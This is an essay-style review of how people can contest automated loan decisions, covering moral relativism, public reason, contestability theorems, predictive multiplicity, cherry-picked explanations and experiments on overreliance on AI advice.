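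*Natural Moralities*, a review of Wong's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, explains that these limits are too broad to pick out one morality. People can share basic values but disagree about which matter more. Wong contrasts moralities that centre on family and community with others that centre on individual rights. An officer who leans towards individual rights may find Nadia quite reasonable in leaning towards family and community, and become less sure that her own view is the only right one. Wong calls this experience moral ambivalence.

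Critics object that relativism leaves no basis for criticising another group's standards. If slavery was permissible by the standards of the United States before the Civil War and impermissible by later ones, a relativist seems able to say that the standards changed but not that they improved. A dissident who challenges her own society's basic standards would also seem to be automatically wrong.

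The objection is partly right, but a relativist can still criticise a group for getting its facts wrong or ignoring its own values. Americans before the Civil War did argue against slavery by appealing to values their country already professed. By Harman's test, a demand could apply to a bank that doesn't yet accept it, if the bank penalises transfers only because it has misread its records. Harman does give up criticism of people who are consistent, well informed and unmoved. Wong gives up less, because on his account a morality fails if it defeats cooperation or prevents people from flourishing, even if everyone in the society accepts it.

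Relativists also have to identify which group's standards apply. Nadia is a resident of an EU country, a customer of the bank and a member of her community, and these groups may have conflicting standards. Users also disagree about whether such conflicts have a single answer. In experiments described in the encyclopedia, people were more likely to say that only one side of a moral disagreement could be right when both sides shared a culture. An explanation that named the standard behind a decision would show users which group's norms the bank had applied, but not why those norms should bind Nadia.

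### Appropriateness as convention

A user may care less about whether a standard is true than about whether people in a given setting will accept a decision. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) take this approach in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, starting from the question of how people who disagree can live together. They think societies contain disagreements that no argument will remove, and stay together because they have ways of preventing and resolving conflict, including a shared sense of what is appropriate. Some AI researchers instead picture a society as a group with a shared underlying goal, in which disagreements come from misunderstanding.

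Their account explains norms in terms of conventions and sanctions. A convention is a pattern of behaviour that people repeat because of precedent. A sanction is anything people say or do to convey approval or disapproval, from a compliment to a ban. A behaviour becomes normative when a large group of strangers shares a convention of sanctioning that encourages it or discourages the alternative. What is appropriate therefore depends on context, may be arbitrary and can change. A comedy-writing assistant and a customer-service program should behave differently, and friends can work out for themselves who pays for dinner in a way that strangers can't.

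Some norms are explicit, meaning that people can state them as rules. Others are implicit, and nobody can put them into a standard form of words. For example, people know when someone is standing too close to them, but they can't state the correct distance and may not know why they enforce it. A bank therefore can't write an implicit norm into a letter explaining a decision. An officer who belongs to the relevant community might see from an explanation that a decision was inappropriate without being able to name the rule it broke, while an outsider could read the same explanation and notice nothing wrong.

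The theory describes how norms work but doesn't establish that they are good. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that appropriateness can stabilise bad behaviour as well as cooperation. If people generally approve of a cruel practice, it counts as normative under the theory. The theory can help a user judge whether a decision fits the norms in force, but the user still has to ask whether those norms are right.

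Philosophers sometimes use "appropriate" more strictly. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, class it with words such as "fitting" and "justified", which apply to how someone responds to a situation. Giving money to Doctors Without Borders because people are dying is appropriate in this sense, but making the same donation because most doctors have brown eyes is not. To judge whether a response was appropriate in this way, a user would need a faithful explanation of the reason for it.

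### Reasons that everyone could accept

Political philosophers have long faced a version of Nadia's problem, because laws bind people who disagree about religion and morality. John Rawls and others answered with the idea of public reason, which requires those who make rules for everyone to justify them by principles that all reasonable people could accept. On this view, the state may not force atheists to obey a law justified only by Catholic doctrine, even if the Pope really knew God's will.

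Binns (2017), in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, applies the idea of public reason to automated decisions. In his example, an applicant who is refused a loan demands a justification. The bank might cite the past success of its machine learning, the science behind its psychometric test or, more fancifully, divine providence, and the applicant might reject any of these. Accountability becomes a formality if the bank's standards prevail, but if the applicant's do, she could block even the most accurate and ethical system. Binns proposes that the bank should have to justify its system by moral and scientific standards that all reasonable people could accept.

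The scientific part matters because people disagree about what a correlation can justify. Binns cites a European court case about women tending to be more responsible drivers. Being a woman may not cause responsible driving, and some people think an insurer needs a cause, not just a correlation, before it treats customers differently. Under public reason, the test would be whether citizens generally accept the alleged cause as true.

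The requirement also limits what decision-subjects can complain about. Suppose landlords have always favoured tenants of one religion, and a new scoring system removes the bias. Tenants who lose their advantage have no grievance that others need to accept, because belonging to a religion isn't a publicly acceptable reason for better treatment.

Public reason then depends on who counts as reasonable. Hardly any principle will win universal acceptance if the term covers anyone who thinks carefully. Agreement comes more easily if it means people who already accept principles such as equal liberty and equality of opportunity, but only because the definition excludes those who disagree. Someone who believes that duties to parents come before individual advancement could have her deepest conviction treated as a private doctrine, while the bank's belief in prudence is accepted as common sense. Binns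 acknowledges that the line is hard to draw and that philosophers disagree about where it falls, and calls public reason a partial answer.

Shared principles may also be too general to decide a case. Nadia and the bank could both endorse equality of opportunity, but the bank might think this requires the same formula for everyone. Nadia might think a formula that penalises family support gives people like her less opportunity.

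### The refusal on each view

Suppose the transfers do predict default, the bank's policy allows staff to take them into account, and nobody has made a factual mistake. The only remaining question is whether the policy was right, and the views differ on that.

| View | Was the refusal appropriate? | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| One principle applied to different circumstances | Yes, if the transfers limit what Nadia can repay | She could pause them in a bad month |
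| Particularism | Nobody can tell without looking at her whole situation | Potentially any fact about her |
| Harman's relativism | The bank did no wrong if its managers accept no demand against the policy | The managers' other commitments already rule the policy out |
| Wong's relativism | Nadia and the bank may each be right by an acceptable morality | The policy undermines cooperation or family life |
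| Leibo and colleagues | Yes, if it fits the lending norms that people generally enforce | People begin to disapprove of lenders who do this |
| Public reason, as Binns applies it | Yes, if repayment risk is a reason that everyone can accept | The policy rests on a contested view of family duty |

Wong also thinks that because serious disagreements are inevitable, any adequate morality must value what he calls accommodation, which includes learning from people one disagrees with and compromising with them. He would probably want the bank to accommodate Nadia after the verdict. It might offer her a smaller loan, or let her show that she has paid her rent as reliably as she has sent her transfers.

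The views differ further if the bank has a worse motive. Suppose transfers predict default just as before, but the managers chose to count them because they share most of the country's contempt for immigrants who send money home. Under public reason, the policy is unjustified, because Nadia has no reason to accept contempt for people like her as a justification. Wong can condemn it if it damages cooperation between her community and everyone else. A particularist can condemn it without citing any principle. Harman can fault the managers only if their contempt depends on ignorance or bad reasoning, or conflicts with something else they accept. On Leibo and colleagues' theory, the policy may fit the country's norms perfectly, which would show how norms can sustain bad behaviour.

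Nadia couldn't tell from the feature attribution which kind of bank she was dealing with, because in both cases it would accurately show that her transfers had raised her estimated risk by 3 percentage points.

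## What can be proved about explanations as evidence

Even if Nadia cannot show that the bank's policy is wrong, she may be able to show that the bank made a mistake by its own standards. That question is narrow enough to treat mathematically, and Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) prove several results about it in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*. Contestability is a person's ability to show that a decision was wrong and have it reversed. They contrast it with "recourse", which means telling people what to change to get a different decision next time. The advice to send her parents €100 a month offers Nadia recourse, but it assumes that the refusal was correct.

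### Three decisions about one applicant

The bank wants to know whether Nadia would repay, which it can't observe. Let y = 1 if she would and y = 0 if she wouldn't. Freiesleben and colleagues define three decisions, each either 1 (approve) or 0 (refuse).

- The **normatively correct decision** is y itself. The bank's basic principle is to lend to people who will repay, so it should approve Nadia if she would.
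- The **epistemically correct decision**, d(x), is the one that her recorded features, x, really warrant. Let p(x) be the true probability that someone with those features repays, and let τ be the bank's threshold. Then d(x) = 1 if p(x) > τ, and d(x) = 0 otherwise.
- The **actual decision** follows the same rule but uses the model's estimate of p and whatever data the bank holds about her. Either may be wrong.

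The bank's limit of 8% risk means τ is 0.92, and the model puts Nadia's probability of repaying at 0.91. If that figure is true, the refusal is epistemically correct, but it is normatively incorrect for the 91 in every 100 such applicants who would have repaid. A cautious lender accepts many such mistakes to avoid defaults, and nobody can tell at the time which of the refused applicants would have repaid.

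Freiesleben and colleagues call a decision "normatively correct" if it fits the decision maker's own principle and threshold. They don't ask whether the bank's principle is good or its threshold fair. They see a practical advantage in this, because most disputes never reach a court, and a bank that stands by its principles should concede when someone shows that it has departed from them.

They then rank what a person might be able to show, from the strongest grounds for reversal to the weakest.

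| Level | What the person can show | Nadia's version |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision misjudged the fact that matters | She would have repaid |
| Epistemic contestability | The decision misjudged what her true features warrant | Her true probability of repaying is above 0.92 |
| Somewhere contestability | The model decides wrongly about someone with similar features | It wrongly approves or refuses a person much like her |
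| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's estimate is off for someone with similar features | It gives a person much like her 0.91 when the truth is 0.90 |

Only the top two levels give the bank a reason to reverse its decision to refuse Nadia. Almost every model makes errors somewhere, so the lower two levels reveal little about her.

### An error somewhere nearby

People who expect explanations to expose mistakes often imagine an explanation that conflicts with common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues examine such conflicts in the most favourable case, where common sense is right.

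Suppose a bank refuses a man who earns €40,000, and the counterfactual explanation is that it would have approved him at €41,000. He objects that people so alike should get the same decision. If he is right, one of the two decisions is wrong, but it could be the approval. Say the true probability of repayment is 0.90 at both incomes and the bank requires 0.92. The bank should then refuse him at either income. The model overestimated the probability at €41,000, and correcting that error wouldn't get him a loan.

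He may also be wrong to expect equal treatment. Any fixed threshold separates some people who barely differ. If the true probability rises from 0.919 to 0.921 between the two incomes, the refusal and the approval are both correct.

Freiesleben and colleagues found an odder case in a model trained on real data. They used 1,000 German credit records to train a decision tree, which sorts applicants by a series of questions. The tree refused someone who asked for 1,344 but would have approved the same person for 1,382. Asking for more money shouldn't make a loan safer, so the model must be wrong about this application or one close to it. That doesn't show whether the applicant deserved a loan. The tree, which had been allowed to grow without limit, also performed poorly overall. It was right about 68% of the test cases, while approving everyone would have been right about 70%. An explanation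 like this gives the bank a good reason to stop using the model, but doesn't show that the bank should reverse this refusal.

A feature attribution proves even less. Nadia's attribution conflicts with her community's view of the transfers. If the community is right, and the attribution comes from LIME and fits the model closely around her case, then some of the model's estimates for cases near hers are wrong. But the model may also have made an error in the opposite direction. It added 3 percentage points to her estimated risk for the transfers and 2 for her short credit history. If the right figures were 0 and 7, her true risk would be 11%, and the bank should still refuse her.

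Freiesleben and colleagues construct a more extreme case, with a decision threshold of 0.5. As the true probability rises from 0.5 to 0.7, their model's estimate falls from 1 to 0.6. LIME would correctly show that the estimate moves the wrong way, and nearly every estimate in that range is wrong. Yet every decision is right, because both probabilities are above the threshold.

They also consider anchors, which are rules naming a few features that are enough to determine the model's decision in nearly all similar cases. For example, the bank might refuse almost everyone who has under two years of credit history and wants more than €8,000. An applicant might believe in a rival rule, such as that anyone who owns a home outright should get the loan. If the rival rule is sound and enough people fall under both rules, the model must be deciding wrongly about some of them.

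Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that this, too, shows only an error somewhere. That is true in their counterexample, where the rival rule doesn't cover the person the decision was about. But if a sound rule did cover the applicant, the refusal would contradict it directly, and she would have shown that the decision about her was wrong. She wouldn't need the anchor for this, only the rule, her own circumstances and the outcome. Their main point still stands, because the explanation adds little to what she could prove.

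### Wrong data and missing facts

Evidence about the applicant herself can show more. The simplest kind is evidence of an error in her data. Suppose the €300 a month in Nadia's file includes €200 that her brother sends from a shared account. The bank's own counterfactual explanation is that it would have approved her at €100. If she can prove that €100 is the true figure, she has shown that the refusal was epistemically incorrect.

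The proof assumes that the model is right about people with the corrected features. A bank that relies on the same model to refuse people can hardly dispute this assumption. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want applicants to see the data used about them and to have "what-if" access, which would let them run the model on a limited number of alternative inputs.

Another kind, which they call overruling evidence, is a relevant fact that the model never considered. A student accused of cheating might produce early drafts and handwritten notes. Nadia might show that she has just paid off another loan. The bank's refusal could be correct given the features it recorded but incorrect once it adds this fact. But the bank has no model that includes the fact, so nobody can calculate her new probability. She has to persuade someone that the fact matters enough, and the two sides end up negotiating.

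Freiesleben and colleagues support hearing such evidence with a theorem that extra information never increases the expected number of normatively incorrect decisions, provided the bank knows the true probabilities. As stated, the theorem holds for a threshold of one half but can fail for a lender as cautious as Nadia's. Suppose 100 applicants each have a 7% risk of default. The bank approves them all, and 7 default. If it instead learns a fact that splits them into 50 people with a 4% risk and 50 with a 10% risk, it approves the safer group, of whom 2 default, and refuses the others, of whom 45 would have repaid. Its mistakes rise from 7 to 47.

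The bank is still better off by its own reckoning. Refusing people whose risk of default is above 8% implies that it considers one default about as bad as turning away 11.5 good customers, so avoiding five defaults outweighs 45 wrong refusals. More information helps the bank make the trade-off it has chosen, but it can leave applicants as a group with more wrong refusals.

### When equally good models disagree

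The remaining kind of evidence comes from models the bank didn't use. Developers make many choices that have no single right answer, such as the random number that starts training. Different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about individuals. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity, or the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which several people give credible but incompatible accounts of the same crime.

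Suppose the bank trains 100 such models and runs Nadia's application through all of them. 38 approve her and 62 refuse. Only one decision is epistemically correct, though nobody knows which. If it is to refuse her, the 38 models are wrong. If it is to approve her, the 62 are wrong. Either way, the estimated chance that a randomly drawn model errs on her application is at least 0.38. Freiesleben and colleagues prove the general form:

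P(a random model errs on x) ≥ min(share of models that approve x, share that refuse x)

The bound holds only if the bank's data about Nadia are accurate and its model is in effect a random draw from the same process as the others. The bank must also have no good reason to think its own model is better, and the developers must sample the models without regard to her application. Even then, the 100 models are only a sample, so the share of all such models that would approve her could plausibly be between about 29% and 48%.

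The bound of 0.38 describes the lottery from which the bank got its model, not the probability that Nadia's refusal was wrong. The split among the models doesn't show whether the refusal was right. Her true probability of repaying could be 0.80, in which case the refusal was correct and the 38 approving models are mistaken. If all 100 models refused her, the bound would be zero, but the refusal could still be wrong, because the models might all have learned the same mistake from the same records.

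Freiesleben and colleagues count disagreement as evidence that can warrant reversing a decision, but a split of 38 to 62 seems too weak for that. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish evidence strong enough to trigger a review from evidence strong enough to overturn a decision. The split would be a good reason for someone to review Nadia's application.

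Estimates of how often models conflict vary widely. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026) proposes reporting the same quantity for each person, calling it the "conflict ratio". The paper uses data from COMPAS, an American tool for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. It compares more than two million simple decision trees of similar accuracy, and for 52% of people, at least one tree's prediction differed from the others. That standard is easy to meet, because one differing tree is enough. The paper's experiment on predicting employment also counted a model as comparable if its accuracy was within 10 percentage points of the best, and a bank could fairly say that such a model was worse than its own.

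The result also depends on how developers build the set of models. Frohnapfel and colleagues created artificial data in which half the cases had random outcomes that no model could predict. When they trained all the models on one fixed sample, the models agreed on many of these cases, which hid the conflict. Resampling the training data for each model exposed most of it, and 200 models revealed nearly as much as 10,000. A bank that changed only the random starting number for each model could therefore overstate how much its models agree.

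Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, found much less conflict. They studied a risk tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009, and trained new models on records of past releases. For people released in 2019, 78 comparable models all agreed in nearly 70% of cases, and most disagreements concerned people near the threshold. Every model had to meet conditions of fairness and common sense, which may have narrowed the differences. Even so, the models varied widely in how much weight they gave to particular features. Two models can therefore agree about a person but produce different explanations of the decision.

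When models disagree, Singh and Castillo would give each prisoner the lowest risk score that any model produces, because they think doubt should favour the accused. This rule wrongly flagged 28% of non-reoffenders, compared with 43% for a single model of the same type. It missed 31% of reoffenders, up from 17%, though the prisons' current tool misses 84%. Under such a rule Nadia would get her loan, but so would anyone whom just one model in 100 approved, and the bank would have more defaults.

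Frohnapfel and colleagues would send people with high conflict ratios to a human instead. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), a study of medical AI, also favours human review of unstable cases. It cites Creel and Hellman's view that an isolated arbitrary decision isn't wrong in itself, unless the person has some other right that makes arbitrariness matter. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026), however, accepts that such a conflict may give an applicant in Nadia's position grounds to question the decision's fairness. If the bank defends its refusal by citing the model's accuracy, she can at least reply that 38 equally accurate models would have approved her.

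### Which errors a counterfactual misses

Nadia might learn what went wrong from a counterfactual explanation, which she couldn't from a disagreement among models. Huang and Grote ask which kinds of error such an explanation would reveal to a layperson when the decision is fully automatic.

Explanations are most promising as evidence in discrimination cases. One example is Kyle Behm, a man with bipolar disorder whose applications for low-skill service jobs failed after he took personality tests. If it is true that a better test score would have got him an interview, he could use that fact, but he would still have to show that his illness lowered his score and had too little bearing on the job. If it were true that he would have got an interview had he been of another race, that fact alone might be enough to show discrimination.

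However, the right counterfactual can be hard to find. An employer's model might reject a Black woman, and still reject her if she were a white woman or a Black man, but select her for an interview if she were a white man. Checking race and sex separately would miss this. Each additional feature roughly doubles the number of combinations to check, so ten features that an employer must not use would require checking 1,023 combinations.

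Sometimes a model is accurate in general but relies on a pattern that doesn't hold for a particular person. Huang and Grote imagine Yaojun, a vegan whom a hospital's model labels as at high risk of chronic fatigue. The counterfactual explanation is that he would be at lower risk if he weren't vegan, which makes sense because vegan diets often contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron. The explanation helps him only if he knows about his condition and understands how it relates to iron and fatigue.

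Counterfactuals are least useful for finding errors in the data. In another of their cases, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because it has the wrong ratio of debt to income on file. She would discover the mistake if the explanation named a ratio she already meets, but not if it told her to save more instead. Showing her the file would be easier and more reliable.

Nadia was lucky that the counterfactual she received mentioned the transfers. Suppose the bank would also have approved her if her credit history had been a year longer. If the bank had told her only that, she might never have learned that her transfers mattered.

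### Choosing the most flattering explanation

*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) warned that businesses can choose which factors to highlight and could use this choice for their own benefit. Other researchers showed how to deceive an auditor outright, and *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) summarises their results. In "fairwashing", described in 2019, a company explains an unfair model by presenting a substitute that makes nearly the same predictions but looks fair.

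In 2020, researchers fooled LIME and SHAP, another popular feature attribution method. Both methods test a model on altered copies of a real case, and many of the copies don't resemble any real person. A company can build a model that discriminates against real applicants but not against the artificial ones, so that the explanations look fair.

A company doesn't need such tricks if it can choose among several explanations. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites an earlier study of six attribution methods that found median rank correlations below 0.5, so the methods often ranked the features quite differently. Part of the reason is that the methods calculate different quantities, so two conflicting rankings may both be correct. That can't explain the result in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026), where rerunning one method on the same credit refusal, which the model had made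 with high confidence, produced substantially different explanations. A bank could rerun such a method until a feature it wanted to hide ranked lower.

*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) describes a lender, Bob, who refuses Alice a loan. He tells her that he would have approved it if she had earned €10,000 more and worked two more years, but not that he would also have approved it if she had been a man. Bob claims to prefer explanations that change as few features as possible, yet he withheld the one that changes only her gender. The paper calls an explanation cherry-picked when it isn't the best available by the provider's real criterion.

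Bob can hide this by choosing his criterion afterwards. In another of their examples, the applicant is a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000. Two of the changes that would have led to approval are:

1. being a man and earning €28,000
2. having a permanent job, earning €26,000 and being a year older.

The explanation that cites being a man and earning more changes two features, while the one that leaves gender out changes three, so the first is better if the lender counts changes. But the lender could instead put all the features on a common scale and measure the distance from the original application. The explanation that leaves gender out is then slightly closer, at 1.025 against 1.044. Both measures are standard, so the lender can present either explanation as the product of a neutral procedure.

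Hinns and colleagues tested whether an auditor would notice a similar scheme on the widely used Adult dataset. Their imaginary provider claimed to prefer explanations with few changes but secretly avoided any that involved sex, marital status or relationship. An auditor who had the provider's code would have found nothing wrong in the first ten cases, but eight of the first 100 explanations would have revealed the deception. Judging explanations by their quality didn't help much either. When the researchers varied the random settings, the runs that avoided sensitive features gave simpler explanations than the unrestricted runs in 25 of 100 comparisons.

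They recommend that regulators and industries fix the procedure for generating explanations in advance, including the measure of quality and the random settings. An auditor who reruns the procedure can confirm that it could have produced the explanation, but can't know how many other explanations the provider discarded.

People might try to catch a selective explainer by comparing the explanations they were given. *Axiomatic Choice* (2025) gives a formal example in which a decision maker tells two people that different rules settled the same decision, so one of them is deceived. They might discover this by comparing explanations. Comparison works less well against cherry-picking, because the counterfactuals a lender gives to different applicants can all be true. Hinns and colleagues think that people who have only the explanations, and know nothing about how the lender produced them, have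 almost no chance of proving that the lender cherry-picked.

### Letting people choose the questions

Huang and Grote would let the decision-subject, rather than the provider, choose several questions to put to the model. Nadia could ask what the model would have decided if she had sent nothing abroad, or the same amount to a different country. She knows her own life better than the bank does, and she would not have to rely on the bank to mention the feature that matters.

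However, someone who can query a model without limit may be able to reconstruct it or infer private information about other people, so the bank would have to restrict the number of questions. Applicants who learn how the model works may also change their behaviour to get a better result, and Huang and Grote note that this is easier for people who are already privileged.

Because Nadia can ask only a few questions, she also has to know which ones to ask. Huang and Grote compare her to a patient who knows everything about her habits but not which one is causing her headaches. They suggest that case workers, who would know the field and earlier disputes, could help people choose. Their help would make counterfactual explanations considerably more expensive than supporters of these explanations often suppose.

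The proposal resembles the what-if access recommended by Freiesleben and colleagues, who argue that EU data-protection law may already entitle people to it. But the two groups would treat some answers differently. Suppose Nadia learns that the bank would have approved her if her transfers had gone to Switzerland. For Huang and Grote, that could trigger a review for discrimination by national origin, even if the bank had accurately estimated her chance of repaying. In Freiesleben and colleagues' framework, the answer would matter only if it helped to show that the bank had misjudged that chance.

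### When the norms are in dispute

Freiesleben and colleagues set this limit deliberately. They accept that people can contest decisions on ethical grounds, and that an epistemically correct decision may be objectionable because the data reflect past discrimination. They leave those complaints to research on fairness and take the decision maker's norms as given.

Suppose that Nadia's file is accurate, her true risk is 9%, she has no further facts to offer and all 100 models refuse her. By their account, she has no grounds to demand a reversal. She could still object that a threshold of 8% is too strict, or that no bank should count supporting one's parents against an applicant, but none of the theorems applies to either objection.

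The bank's own rules about what staff may count are easier to accommodate, because epistemic correctness is always relative to a set of features. If the bank's policy allows only contractual commitments, the transfers shouldn't be in that set, and the right estimate for Nadia ignores them, even if it predicts less well.

In that case, a faithful feature attribution showing that the transfers raised her estimated risk would prove that the bank had broken its policy, whether or not she would have repaid. To get the loan as well, she would have to show that her estimated risk without the transfers was no more than 8%.

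## Experiments on spotting wrong and unfair decisions

An attribution showing that the bank broke its own policy helps Nadia only if somebody reads it and notices the violation. The loan officer is well placed to do so, and researchers have run many experiments on people in her position. Typically, volunteers make a series of decisions with advice from an AI system that is sometimes wrong. Some volunteers also see explanations, and the researchers compare how often each group follows the bad advice.

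Careful studies measure overreliance by what people do when the system's advice is wrong, and disuse by what they do when it is right. Counting how often people agree with the system isn't enough. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out that agreement doesn't show whether people were right to begin with or how the advice affected them. An officer who agrees with 90 recommendations out of 100 might have made the same 90 decisions alone.

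### Job applicants with the wrong score

Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, asked 218 people to rate six applicants for a job as an insurance and finance clerk. They read each CV, saw an algorithm's estimate of the applicant's suitability, from 0% to 100%, and gave their own rating on the same scale. For three applicants, the algorithm's score matched the suitability that six graduate students of organisational psychology had established beforehand. For the other three, it was 40 percentage points too low, so an applicant who merited 60% got 20%.

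Half the volunteers also saw a bar chart showing how five features, such as work experience and English skills, had raised or lowered the score. When the score was wrong, the chart was wrong in the same direction. One applicant had an above-average final grade and spoke fluent English, but the chart showed both lowering the score. Anyone who compared the chart with the CV could have seen that something was wrong, and the researchers expected the charts to help.

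The charts had the opposite effect, as volunteers who saw them stayed closer to the wrong scores than those who didn't. The correlation between seeing a chart and departing from a wrong score was −0.17, or about a third of a standard deviation, compared with only −0.05 for the right scores. Volunteers overall still noticed many of the errors, since their ratings differed from the wrong scores by an average of 27 points and from the right ones by 15.

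This effect is small, with the charts accounting for about 3% of the variation in how far people departed from the wrong scores. The paper gives the same effect size, a partial eta squared of 0.03, for the difference between right and wrong scores, but that must be a misprint, because its test statistic (F = 239.35) implies about 0.53. The paper also reports p < .001 for the finding that charts mattered more when scores were wrong, but the F of 7.40 implies about .007. That result is still unlikely to be due to chance, but it comes from an exploratory analysis and needs repeating.

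Hunsicker and colleagues argue that people notice errors because the errors violate their expectations. After rating each applicant, the volunteers said how closely the algorithm's score matched what they had expected. On a five-point scale of surprise, wrong scores averaged 3.36 and right ones 2.74. In the researchers' statistical model, surprise accounted for all of the trust lost because of wrong scores. People also departed from wrong scores by 12.3 points more than from right ones, and surprise accounted for only 5.3 of those points. Part of the remainder may reflect anchoring, in which people start from a number they have seen and don't adjust far enough.

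Disagreement may cause surprise as well as result from it. The volunteers answered the question about surprise after giving their own ratings, and someone who has just rated an applicant at 50% will naturally say that 20% was unexpected. The researchers had also preregistered a different model, centered on the algorithm's perceived competence, and switched to expectations while writing the paper.

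Violated expectations don't explain the charts' effect. Hunsicker and colleagues had predicted that charts would make wrong scores more surprising, but they did not. The charts did make people feel that they understood the algorithm better. The researchers hypothesize that the mere presence of an explanation can persuade people, and leave this for others to test.

### Does explaining cause overreliance?

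An earlier study by Bansal and colleagues, from 2021, found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. According to *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), the person and AI together were no more accurate with explanations than when the person saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

Two experiments from 2026 give weaker support. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) had 200 people judge whether each of twelve used cars was worth more than $15,000, with advice from an AI. The model was 98% accurate, so the researchers altered some of its inputs to make it wrong half the time. About half the participants saw feature attributions. Over the twelve tasks, participants switched from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one about once on average, and from a wrong answer to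 the AI's correct one 0.6 times, so the advice made them slightly less accurate.

Matschak and colleagues conclude that explanations can encourage overreliance. People who saw attributions found the AI more transparent, and people who found it more transparent tended to think it more competent and more responsible for the outcome. People who held these beliefs more strongly tended to follow more bad advice. But among people who held them equally strongly, those who found the AI more transparent followed less bad advice.

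The evidence for this chain is mostly correlational. The researchers randomly assigned who saw an attribution, but not who found the AI transparent or competent. People inclined to trust machines might see the AI as transparent and competent and also follow its bad advice. The direct correlation between seeing an attribution and wrongly following the AI was only 0.105, too weak to distinguish from chance in a sample of 200.

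In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) found no significant effect of explanations on overreliance. They asked people to imagine working in a university's student support office and to predict which students would drop out. The 298 people in the analysis all saw the same 15 students, and the simulated AI was wrong about four of them. Some participants also saw the three features that best supported each of the AI's predictions.

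The experiment also varied when volunteers saw the AI's prediction. Some saw it immediately, while others had to answer first and could then revise their answer. Deciding first made overreliance worse, multiplying the odds of accepting a wrong prediction by about 1.6 (β = 0.46, p = .001), even though it is a popular remedy for overreliance and Matschak and colleagues recommend it. Spillner and colleagues acknowledge that this result conflicts with earlier research. In a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, deciding first reduced overreliance, and veterinary radiologists in another study agreed with an AI less often when they had made their own assessment first.

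A bank therefore can't assume that its officer will be more critical if she writes down her own view before seeing the model's estimate. But the result comes from only four wrong predictions, about students the volunteers knew only on paper, so it isn't a good reason to abandon the practice. It also doesn't count against Buijsman's proposal, under which the officer never sees the estimate.

Spillner and colleagues also found only a weak correlation (0.25) between how much people said they trusted the AI and how often they agreed with it. A bank that surveyed its officers about their trust in the model would therefore learn little about whether they catch its mistakes. Explanations slightly raised reported trust among people who decided first and slightly lowered it among those who didn't.

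A much smaller study, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), separated the effect of the AI's answer from that of the explanation. Its 27 participants solved visual logic puzzles first alone, then with the AI's answer, then with an explanation of it. Their accuracy rose when they saw the answer and levelled off when they saw the explanation, but their confidence rose only with the explanation. The same pattern would be a problem in a loan officer, because a more confident officer has less reason to take a second look.

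In the study behind *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), volunteers often didn't consider the explanations in detail, which surprised the researchers. An explanation can't help people spot an error if they don't read it, though having one might still reassure them.

### When people do catch mistakes

Overreliance isn't inevitable. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people used an AI assistant to check whether cases met the requirements for a default judgment, which a court can issue against someone who hasn't responded to a lawsuit. They caught most but not all of its wrong recommendations, and they gained more from the correct ones than they lost from the wrong ones. Checking one requirement at a time may have helped, because it gives reviewers something definite to look for.

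Disuse may be the more common problem. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a 2025 review by Hemmer and colleagues that found people rejected good advice more often than they accepted bad advice, although this varied a great deal with the context. The volunteers rating job applicants made both mistakes, and they moved an average of 15 points away from scores that were already right.

The largest summary of earlier work is a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, which pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people with AI help did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks, and explanations made no significant difference. The AI systems in those experiments are now old, but newer work shows some of the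 same pattern. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), researchers gave people a model's top two answers to 122 questions on which the model had low confidence. This raised people's accuracy on the 46 questions the model had got right, but not meaningfully on the 76 it had got wrong.

An officer's average accuracy can rise even as she catches fewer of the model's mistakes, and catching mistakes is what matters to Nadia. Suppose a model makes the right recommendation on 90 of 100 applications. Without explanations, an officer follows 80 of the 90 right recommendations and rejects 5 of the 10 wrong ones, so she makes 85 correct decisions. Explanations make her more compliant, and she now follows 88 of the right recommendations but rejects only 2 of the wrong ones, for a total of 90 correct decisions.

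Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, did separate the two situations, and one of their tasks was approving loans. They reanalysed data from 242 people. Some had seen feature attributions for each case, and others had seen a more general account of the model, such as a rule. When the AI was right but unsure, people who saw attributions made the correct decision about 59% of the time, compared with 49% for those who saw the general account. A high confidence score from the AI helped more than either kind of explanation.

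When the AI was wrong and unsure, attributions made people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking less likely to copy its mistake, but made people who do enjoy it more likely to. This is the opposite of what one might expect, and it comes from only 133 decisions (p = .041). The size of the effect is also unclear. According to the paper's text, attributions cut copying in the first group from 28% to 11%, but its regression coefficients imply a fall from about 81% to 62% in the hiring task.

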